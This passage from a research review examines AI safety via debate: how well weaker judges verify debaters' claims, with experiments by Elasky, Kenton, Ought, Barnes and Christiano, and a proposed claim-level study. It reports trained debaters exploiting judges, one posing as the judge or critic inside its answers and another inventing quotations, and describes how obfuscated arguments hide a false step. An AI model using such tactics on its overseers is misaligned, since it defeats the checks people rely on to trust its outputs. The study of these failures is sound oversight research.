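This contrast, like the quotes-only test by Khan and colleagues, suggests that much of debate's benefit comes from finding evidence. Debaters have less to add when the judge already has all the evidence. But a judge who cannot see the text can do little better than guess when answering alone, which also leaves more room for debate to help. The question sets differed in subject and difficulty as well. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that training had prepared their judge models better for answering questions than for judging debates, which would matter most where the judge had a real chance of answering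 correctly alone.

The mixed results could also have arisen either because the judges could not check the debaters' arguments or because they could but did not. The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Half were on logic puzzles that list premises such as "Fae is a cat" and ask whether a conclusion follows, so the judge had everything needed to check each step. In 11 of these 12 debates, the judge made a logical error, and the debater with the right answer had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

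A judge who makes a logical error may have tried to check and failed, so these cases don't prove that the judge ignored the objections. They also don't show how often judges used good objections correctly, since the sample contains only wrong verdicts. Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding either didn't change their accuracy or lowered it. The researchers suggest that weaker judges may have followed their own reasoning over better reasoning from the debaters.

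### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) looks more directly at what judges do with an argument they could check. In its experiments, a proposer model writes a solution to a problem, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, says whether the solution is correct. The critic is free to agree. Both then argue their positions for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than a consultancy in which the expert is told to mislead half the time, because no model has to defend an answer it would not have given.

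The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The judge sees the full problem and the full proposed answer.

They measured the judges' performance with macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts nearly everything. F1 is calculated separately for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". For each label it combines precision, the share of answers given that label that deserved it, with recall, the share of answers deserving it that received it:

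F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70%, but F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who accepts 63 of the correct answers and rejects 24 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 87% and a macro-F1 of 0.85.

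The table shows how many percentage points macro-F1 rose when the critic took part, and how often the judge verified something for itself before giving a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Verified, no critic | Verified, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
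| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges. For the last two, the data rule out large gains but not gains of about three points. The result for the larger Qwen pair also depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more robust estimate.

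Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. The published counts imply that the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 61% of wrong solutions without a critic and 33% with one. It accepted about 95% of correct solutions in both cases. The gpt-oss judge accepted about 42% of wrong solutions with or without a critic. These rates are for whole answers, and the proposers were trying to solve the problems, not to find wrong solutions that the judge would miss.

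### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise.

There is fairly good evidence that debate needs a critic who is better than the judge. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them, so this difference alone cannot explain why debate helped only three of the judges. But in the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers. The researchers also had a model of the critic's size judge the same transcripts in place of the Qwen3.5-35B judge. Without a critic, the new judge did much better than the original,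 with a macro-F1 of 0.81 instead of 0.69. With a critic, it did hardly any better than the original, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Two transcripts illustrate what the researchers mean by verifying a claim. In one, a program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, that met a numerical target. The proposer's code accepted some targets that no tree can meet. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the code. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the code's lower limit was too low. The judge worked out the correct limit and tested a case neither debater had tried, with three points and a target of 3. The lowest possible total for three points is 5. The judge then rejected the code.

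In the other transcript, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed on an input of 0, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table of test cases, and in the row for 0 it wrote that the program had a special rule for that input and printed 1. The code was only three lines long and had no such rule. The judge could have checked the objection by tracing those lines, and its table made it look as if it had, but it dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

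### How the researchers measured checking

A model, Claude Opus, coded the transcripts by answering a set of questions about each verdict, such as whether the judge had derived anything for itself and whether it had relied on the debaters' statements. A verdict counted as verification if the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the code on an input, working out a puzzle's rule from the examples or constructing a counterexample. If the judge merely restated what a debater had said, the verdict counted as a shortcut.

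For code, the reviewer read about 20 transcripts of each possible outcome: correct solutions accepted, correct solutions rejected, wrong solutions accepted and wrong solutions rejected. The rates in the table combine the two kinds of correct verdict. Each rate for code is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, so its margin of error is roughly 10 to 13 points. The researchers had not yet compared the reviewer's labels with human ratings, and the reviewer came from the same model family as one of the judges it rated at 100%, which could have biased its ratings. But such bias is unlikely to explain why one judge's rate fell from 82% to 31% when a critic joined.

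That judge, gpt-oss-20B, gave the right verdict about 82% of the time without a critic and 83% with one, while its rate of visible checking fell by more than half. The hypothetical judges who all scored 84% differed in the same way, but here both scores come from one model working on the same set of problems. A researcher who looked only at final accuracy would have missed the drop in checking.

It is less clear what the judge did instead of checking. It may have used agreement between the proposer and critic as a cue, which would often point to the right answer. The reviewer found that the judge tended to take shortcuts when it had statements from both. Alternatively, the written checks in the consultancies may have contributed little to the verdicts. A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached a decision, and the saved gpt-oss transcripts omit any hidden reasoning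 that the provider didn't return.

### What five pairs cannot separate

The case that debate needs a judge who checks claims is weaker, because no pair combined a better critic with a judge who seldom verified. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic had no advantage, so even a judge who checked carefully might not have benefited. The three successful pairs also used the more capable models, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate their two conditions from general capability.

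A judge that seldom verified claims might still do well with a better critic by believing it. Given the critic's record on the code problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge would have had a macro-F1 of about 0.86 if it had copied the critic's opinion every time, slightly above the 0.83 it achieved. Its improvement from 0.69 therefore doesn't show that it checked anything. The only evidence of checking comes from the coded transcripts.

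Copying the critic would be a poor strategy if the critic were trained to win, because the judge would accept its false objections too. Even these untrained critics sometimes invented faults. In between 3% and 11% of their opinions on code, they rejected a correct solution, often citing a faulty trace of the program. In one case, a critic left out a step that reduced a counter, concluded that the program would fail, and repeated the trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

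The verification rates also don't measure whether each check was right, because nobody scored the individual checks. The reviewer recorded whether the judge had done work of its own, and the tests established whether the final verdict was correct. A judge could trace a program incorrectly, reach the right verdict anyway and still count as having verified it. Depending on the format, the reviewer described 30% to 75% of the correct rejections by the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, as lucky, because the judge had not done the work to justify them.

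On the grid puzzles, judges who accepted a wrong answer had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against it without testing the rule itself. Judges who rejected a correct answer had usually done plenty of work but made mistakes in it. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a supposed bug involving the number −1. The line just above the one the judge objected to prevented that bug.

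Telling judges to check claims may make their judgments worse. On the code problems, the original instructions told the judge to trace the program independently and to distrust the proposer's defence. When the researchers removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved from 0.69 to 0.77 without a critic and changed little with one. The gpt-oss judge got worse, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Even with the instructions to verify independently, its rate of visible checking in debates was only 31%.

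### Judges facing trained debaters

Nobody had trained those proposers to convince the judge. In their 2026 experiments on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues trained both Alice, who writes the solutions, and Bob, who criticises them, against a weaker, fixed judge. Changes in how it judged therefore came from what the debaters gave it to read.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the known answers:

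MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of correct answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The judge in the earlier example, who accepted 63 of 70 correct answers and rejected 24 of 30 wrong ones, scores 0.69. The researchers treated a fall in this score during training as a sign that Alice was exploiting the judge.

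When Alice had no opponent, it fell steadily. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice had learned to add comments to her solutions in which she posed as the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time.

One such solution concerned a secretary who always types the letter on top of the pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed before lunch. The problem is to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, although it might already have been typed or arrive later in the afternoon. She then wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no Bob. The judge called her reasoning sound. But the judge's own summary put letter 9 at the end of the afternoon, while Alice had put it at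 the beginning, so the judge evidently hadn't compared the two.

When Bob took part, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the judge kept working through solutions step by step. In one debate, Alice based her answer on her claim that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. Bob objected that the sum could never be that low. The judge did the algebra, found that such a case would require the value to be exactly 3, and ruled against Alice. In another debate, Bob made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the solution and dismissed the objection. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, and their analysis of behaviour was partly automated, so the examples don't show how often the judge's checks were right.

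They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed, even though Alice's solution was in the same transcript and comparing the two would have shown that the quotations were invented. But a judge with so little room to reason may not have been able to make that comparison reliably.

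When Alice could reply to Bob, the weakened judge remained more reliable than it did with Bob's criticism alone, and Alice's accuracy came close to what she achieved with the normal judge. The normal judge did not benefit from the extra round. Alice's replies contained accusations and words in capital letters, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. The researchers regard the improvement as tentative evidence that extra rounds of debate help.

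Another of their experiments comes close to the combination missing from the five pairs, in which the critic knows more than the judge makes use of. They trained Bob with access to the true answers in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, he learned reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too hard to change, but they had not yet investigated which. Evidently, a critic's ability to recognise errors does not automatically enable the judge to recognise them.

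### True facts and unsound verdicts

A judge could confirm every fact in a debate and still draw the wrong conclusion, as Alice hoped when she used genuine quotations about the valve. The detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues (October 2026) come close to isolating this problem. The researchers let the two debaters interpret the story's evidence differently but told them not to invent evidence or bring in outside facts. Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 rewritten ones, which applied four rhetorical techniques to each side in two versions, for a total of 68 debates. Participants had not read the story and earned a bonus for naming the true culprit.

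Verdicts still shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for logical fallacies to 11.1 for greater length, though none was statistically significant on its own. If the debaters followed their instructions, the shift came from how they selected, arranged and interpreted true statements, so checking those statements against the story would not have exposed a lie.

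Some of the shift may not have been a mistake in reasoning. The longer versions included an additional supporting reason, which a judge may reasonably give weight to. Participants also didn't know whether the facts were true. Professional jargon, for instance, might have worked by making a true statement more believable. If so, telling participants that the facts were true would have reduced its effect. The study does not show how much of the shift would remain if participants had known that every fact was true.

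Of the participants who correctly identified the rewritten side, 48% had chosen it, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased.

Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But each story had a fixed speaking order, with that side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could come from the order or from two of the stories being easier to solve.

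## Experiments that put single claims or steps to the test

In most debate experiments, the judge rules only on the whole question, but a few have had judges assess one claim or one step at a time. The most direct dates from January 2020, when the research organisation Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues. They divided short arguments about film reviews into steps and showed each judge one step without the others.

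### One step per judge

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident either that the claim was true or that it was false, and argued for it in both cases. A second expert who had read the review added rebuttals, which could only be quotations. The judges had not read the review.

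Each argument came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the main claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the main claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

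Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. The depth-2 versions had 4.2 steps on average, and at least four people judged each step.

A step passed if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates for it reached a chosen threshold, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. The 50th percentile is the middle judge's estimate, and the 1st percentile is roughly the most sceptical judge's.

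At depth 0 the judges were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. For each depth, Ought then looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
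| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 (36%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

These are true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates for small arguments, not single steps. At depth 2, almost no false claims passed, but most true ones also failed, partly because every step had to pass. If judgements of different steps were independent and each step passed about 81% of the time, an argument with about four steps would pass 42% of the time.

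The rates depend heavily on the settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data. The depth-2 row uses the 1st percentile and a pass mark of 23%, so a single very sceptical judge could make an argument fail. With the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, 12 of the 24 true claims and 9 of the 25 false ones pass on the same judgements. The stricter settings reject eight more false claims and only two more true ones. Some of that improvement is probably luck, since Ought picked the best result from many combinations of settings and found that few gave good results.

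Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even those with false claims. All the judges found some of the true claims convincing, but there was no false claim that all of them confidently rejected. The experts thought their false claims were more obviously false than the judges did, so a researcher who relied on experts to decide which claims are easy to check would overestimate how well judges can check them.

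### Missing evidence

Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under the more lenient settings. In eight, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because no quotation from the review stated it.

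Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of the film's characters was a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review. Reviews could be about 5,000 characters long, while rebuttals were limited to 200. Anyone with the whole review could have checked the claim, but the judges had too little of it to do so reliably.

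Short quotations also made some true claims hard to support. A reviewer might convey that a film is good through two paragraphs of description without saying so. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the 12 rejections of true claims, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight. The true-acceptance rate therefore partly reflects how well the experts argued.

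Ought lists several other limitations. Its own employees wrote the claims and arguments, knew the study's goals, and chose claims that suited depth-2 arguments. Some people judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded judgements that participants reported as affected. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read than depth-1 judges. Even so, the results do not establish that depth 2 worked better than depth 1, so they leave open whether breaking an argument into smaller steps helps judges.

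The experts also gave probabilities for the subclaims, so researchers could use this dataset to score judgements of each one. The step from subclaims to main claim would need a separate label, because a false main claim can follow validly from a false subclaim, and a judge who calls that step valid is right. Unlike a trained debater, the experts had no chance to learn which false claims these judges tended to accept.

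### When the judge can look a claim up

Ought's judges had to weigh the evidence for each step themselves. In a 2026 experiment, language-model judges had a claim oracle, an aid that shows whether the source supports a single stated claim. The judges still had to choose which claims to check and work out what the answers implied.

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three invented worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. For example, one question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask an oracle, another copy of the 70B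 model, about a limited number of factual claims from the debate. The oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won:

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39. With two checks, the 70B judge made about 30 mistakes instead of six on the same debates, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 8B judge's extra mistakes with one check could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear whether 20 checks eliminated errors, since a judge with a true error rate of 7% would get all 39 debates right about 6% of the time.

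The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these errors. In about 60% of the 70B judge's errors of this kind, the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and the oracle called it false. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the party had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". Instead it answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

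In about 80% of the cases for the 8B judge, it asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle correctly confirmed the statement, and the judge concluded that this debater had the better argument. This would happen in the valve debate if Alice mentioned the pump's age and the judge confirmed it, then trusted her about Dessa. A perfect oracle would not prevent this mistake, because the judge learned the truth about one claim and drew the wrong conclusion about another.

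### What a judge with no checks can show

In the debates without checks, the 70B judge was right 98% of the time, even though it had no access to the invented world and saw no verified quotations. This figure is close to a direct measurement of *u*, the judge's accuracy from indirect cues in the formula for final accuracy.

But 98% is far higher than the accuracy of judges in the story debates, who at least had quotations. This suggests that the debates were unusually easy. The dishonest debaters had no training in deceiving judges and gave the first argument they generated, instead of choosing the most persuasive of several. The questions may also have given the answers away. In the published example, the right answer mentions a year and a 60% loss of toll revenue, while the wrong answer has no figures. The experiment had no condition in which the judge saw only the question and the two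 answers, so nobody can tell how much of the 98% came from the debate. The judge was also the same model as the debaters, so it may have found the same things plausible.

The harm from checking may also be an artefact, particularly for the 70B judge, because so much of it came from the oracle's mistakes. In *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a funding proposal on Manifund, a collaborator of the experimenter proposes a follow-up with a better oracle, stronger models and more persuasive arguments. The collaborator acknowledges that both causes of error may be products of the original design.

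This set-up tests whether the judge asks the oracle about the claims that matter and draws the right conclusions from the answers. Even with a reliable oracle, it would not measure whether the judge can verify claims, because the oracle verifies them.

### Physics debates that end in one claim

In the original proposal, the debaters choose which claim the judge should check. Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI tested this with people in 2019 and 2020. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), explain that they first tried several tasks, including debates about a text that the judge could see only in short quotations. They settled on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, because these require concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large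 air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the debate away from weak points.

The researchers therefore introduced a structure much closer to the 2018 theory. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round was about one disputed objection, and the judge's decision on the final round settled the whole debate. To make the test harder, the dishonest debater chose which objection to pursue.

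This structure made ambiguity a serious problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill over only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, and it doesn't. A judge asked about each step separately could reasonably accept both by reading "displacement" differently each time. Experimenters have to settle what a claim like this means before they can measure whether a judge verifies it.

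The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it cannot choose a convenient meaning. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers let them go back and replay the debate after an unexpected answer. They also proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

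### One bad step that nobody can find

The structured debates also revealed a problem the researchers could not fix. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), report that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is flawed.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large prime numbers that nobody has published. Suppose Bob correctly says that smaller numbers divide it, and Alice says that it is prime. Bob can use a primality test, which quickly establishes whether a number has factors without finding them, and he can supply a proof that the test works. Alice picks a number X and makes two claims:

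1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but to say which, he would have to know roughly where a factor lies. (The example needs one refinement. One prime factor is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it, so Bob could always identify a false claim if Alice's two claims covered every number. She has to divide up only the numbers below the square root, which is enough to make her argument.)

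Bob guesses a range, and Alice splits it in the same way, until the range is short enough for the judge to divide RSA-2048 by every number in it. The judge can do this perfectly, but only one of an astronomical number of ranges contains a factor. The judge will almost certainly check a range without one, find that Alice's last claim is true, and declare her the winner.

In this debate, Alice would nearly always win even though the judge would never accept a false leaf claim. The dispute over "forgetful functors" fails differently, because the debaters find the crucial inference but the judge may be unable to assess it. Testing judges on single claims would reveal a leaf they cannot check, but not an obfuscated argument, whose leaves may all be easy to check. To detect an obfuscated argument, researchers would also have to test whether the debaters can find the false leaf. Final accuracy falls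 in both cases, so it does not distinguish between them.

Alice can also respond to Bob's difficulty by claiming that his proof, too, contains an error that she cannot find either. Barnes and Christiano do not think this would work for RSA-2048. Bob could reply that checking his proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so her failure to find an error is stronger evidence than his. They worry about subjects in which honest and dishonest arguments look more alike.

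They give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. She can split each claim again in a similar way, using new statements with a 50% chance of being true. That gives four claims, each with a 25% chance of being the one false claim. After five rounds of splitting there are 32 claims, each with only about a 3% chance of being false.

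### Telling 100% from 96%

Disagreements about single claims become very small in arguments like these. Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest arguments about physics questions. They had around 30 claims with less than half of each argument filled in. In the largest disagreement about a leaf claim, the honest debater put the probability that it was true at roughly 100%, and the dishonest debater put it at roughly 96%.

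Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of the claim to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable". It is so high partly because their scoring rule penalises a confident mistake heavily and gives only a small reward for being slightly more confident about something true. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater scores higher only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure.

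The numbers would be much the same in an obfuscated argument with 25 leaf claims, one of them false. Alice would say she was certain of each claim, and Bob, who knows only that one is wrong, would give each a 96% chance of being true. The judge has to distinguish this argument from an honest one in which all 25 claims are true. Suppose the judge had time to check every leaf but wrongly rejected 5% of true claims, independently. The judge would then reject at least one claim in about 72% of arguments in which every claim is true. With a 1% error rate, the figure would still be 22%. Ought's judges disagreed widely about short claims about film reviews, so people judging unfamiliar physics seem unlikely to make so few errors.

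*Debate update* does not report how often judges decided leaf claims correctly, but it does describe how the researchers chose their judges. Workers recruited online had judged poorly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This helps separate judges who lack the knowledge to check a claim from those who are not trying.

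### How strong the evidence for obfuscation is

The published examples of obfuscated arguments concern three physics problems: the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The evidence that nobody can find the errors is mostly the researchers' own assessment. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at producing them. She thought she might recognise a suspicious argument about mechanics but would have no idea what to look for in quantum physics. When a reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the reply was "not systematically".

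Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote, citing Barnes, that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work". It did arise in debates between people, but those debates do not show how often it would decide the outcome.

Later experiments have done little to settle this. Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025) summarised a new protocol designed to withstand obfuscation. Barnes commented that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought they might be rare in practice, because they may be hard to construct for most claims. The honest debaters in her own experiments might also have done better with arguments that drew on more independent evidence. Irving replied that scalable oversight experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

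An underpowered experiment is too small or too insensitive to detect an effect that may be there. Michael and colleagues ran 154 human debates, of which 24 ended in wrong verdicts. If obfuscation had made the honest side lose 2% of the debates, it would account for about three of those verdicts, too few to stand out. More debates of the same kind might not help much, because a debater who suspects a false claim about a short story can search the story, which gives a liar little opportunity to hide an error from an opponent.

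Barnes argued for using better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and for testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Experiments that test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, which pushes researchers towards cheap and shallow ones. Recent work still mostly scores verdicts. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was.

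Some newer resources, such as *FindTheFlaws* (2025), make it easier to study individual steps. Its datasets contain long solutions to difficult problems, some verified as correct by experts and others with the specific errors marked, so researchers can test whether a critic finds the flawed step. On some of them, experts still did better than the best models tested. But the datasets alone do not show whether a weaker judge could recognise an error once a critic had pointed it out, or whether a debater could construct errors that are harder to find.

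Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, scored probabilities for individual subclaims while training models on the new protocol. A prover model took the claim that a particular answer to a *QuALITY* question was correct and broke it into subclaims. An estimator model then gave the probability that each subclaim was true, and stronger models labeled each one true or false. The score was the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimator's probability and the label (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.

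Guan and Hou report that the training failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what the models learn in training, not just to the models' size. But both the prover and the estimator started as a model with 1 billion parameters, which may have been too small to assess claims about a long story. In runs without training, some scores looked perfect because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

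The labels are also less certain than the scores suggest. Guan and Hou rely on strong models as the source of truth because people can easily answer *QuALITY*'s questions after reading the text. But the estimator's scores are for subclaims that the prover invented, and the dataset's human-checked answers do not cover those.

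## Designs that score the judge on every claim

Researchers could measure how well judges verify single claims without staging any new debates. Michael and colleagues published the transcripts of their human debates, and Khan and colleagues published their own debate transcripts along with 6,476 human judgements. Someone who has read the story could label most of the claims in these transcripts true or false, and new judges who have not read it could then try to judge which claims are true. The false claims are suitable for this test because debaters chose them while trying to win.

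What follows is a proposal for such a study. Most of its steps have precedents in research on fact-checking and summaries.

1. Split each transcript into single claims, leaving out any that merely restate one of the two answers. If Alice asserts something and Bob denies it, count it once.
2. Have two people who have read the whole story label each claim true, false or undetermined. They also say whether the attached quotation supports it, and mark the deciding claim.
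3. Have new judges who have not read the story read the transcript and give the probability that each claim is true. They then give a verdict on the whole question and name the claim that decided it for them.
4. Have a separate group of new judges skip the claims and give only the verdict and the claim that decided it.

The closest precedent for the first two steps is *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), in which five language models summarised 26 recent books and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, each understandable on its own. Hired readers who had already read the books for pleasure labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. The dataset cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. *QuALITY*'s stories are short enough that labellers could read them for the task, and one set of labels would serve every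 group of judges.

The third step is the new one. It gives claims from a debate to people who have seen only the debate. These new judges should see the original judge's questions, since the debaters answered them, but not the probabilities that judge gave after each round. Language models could also serve as judges, but Michael and colleagues warn that models were probably trained on these public-domain stories. Model judges should therefore also rate the claims without the transcript, to show how well they can do from training alone.

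### A worked transcript

Suppose Alice and Bob again debate who shut the valve. Alice says the narrator states plainly that Dessa did it, and quotes "She had shut the valve herself". She adds that Maro told the captain "I never touched it", and that he was telling the truth. Bob says Maro turned the wrench until the water stopped, and quotes "Maro taking the wrench from her and turning until it stopped". He also says that the pump was brand new and that Maro lied because he was afraid of the captain.

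| Claim | Readers' label | Does the quotation support it? | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The narrator states as fact that Dessa shut the valve | False | No | 30% |
| 2. Maro told the captain he never touched the valve | True | Yes | 95% |
| 3. Maro was telling the truth | False | No | 20% |
| 4. Maro turned the wrench until the water stopped (deciding claim) | True | Partly | 45% |
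| 5. The pump was brand new | False | No quotation | 70% |
| 6. Maro lied because he was afraid of the captain | Undetermined | No quotation | 60% |

The judge accepts a claim by giving it a probability above 50%. Excluding claim 6, which the story does not settle, the judge accepts one of the two true claims and one of the three false ones, getting three out of five right. The Brier score is the average of 0.70², 0.05², 0.30², 0.20² and 0.55², or 0.185, which is somewhat better than the 0.25 the judge would get by answering 50% every time.

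The judge then reaches the right verdict, giving a 65% chance that Maro shut the valve, and names claim 3 as the reason because the denial sounded like a guilty man's. But the judge rejected the deciding claim after wondering whether "it" in Bob's quotation meant the water or the wrench.

### Ninety per cent overall, 55% where it matters

Researchers who pool the transcripts should keep the true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates separate. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) reports both rates for panels of language models that judge factual claims, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false.

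Experiments also need to report judges' accuracy separately for deciding claims, the ones that settle the question. Suppose 145 debates each contain one deciding claim and five incidental ones, such as what Maro told the captain. If judges correctly assess 97% of the 725 incidental claims and 55% of the 145 deciding claims, they correctly assess 783 of 870 claims overall, or 90%. Reporting that judges can verify 90% of claims would be accurate but badly misleading, because they do little better than chance on the deciding claims.

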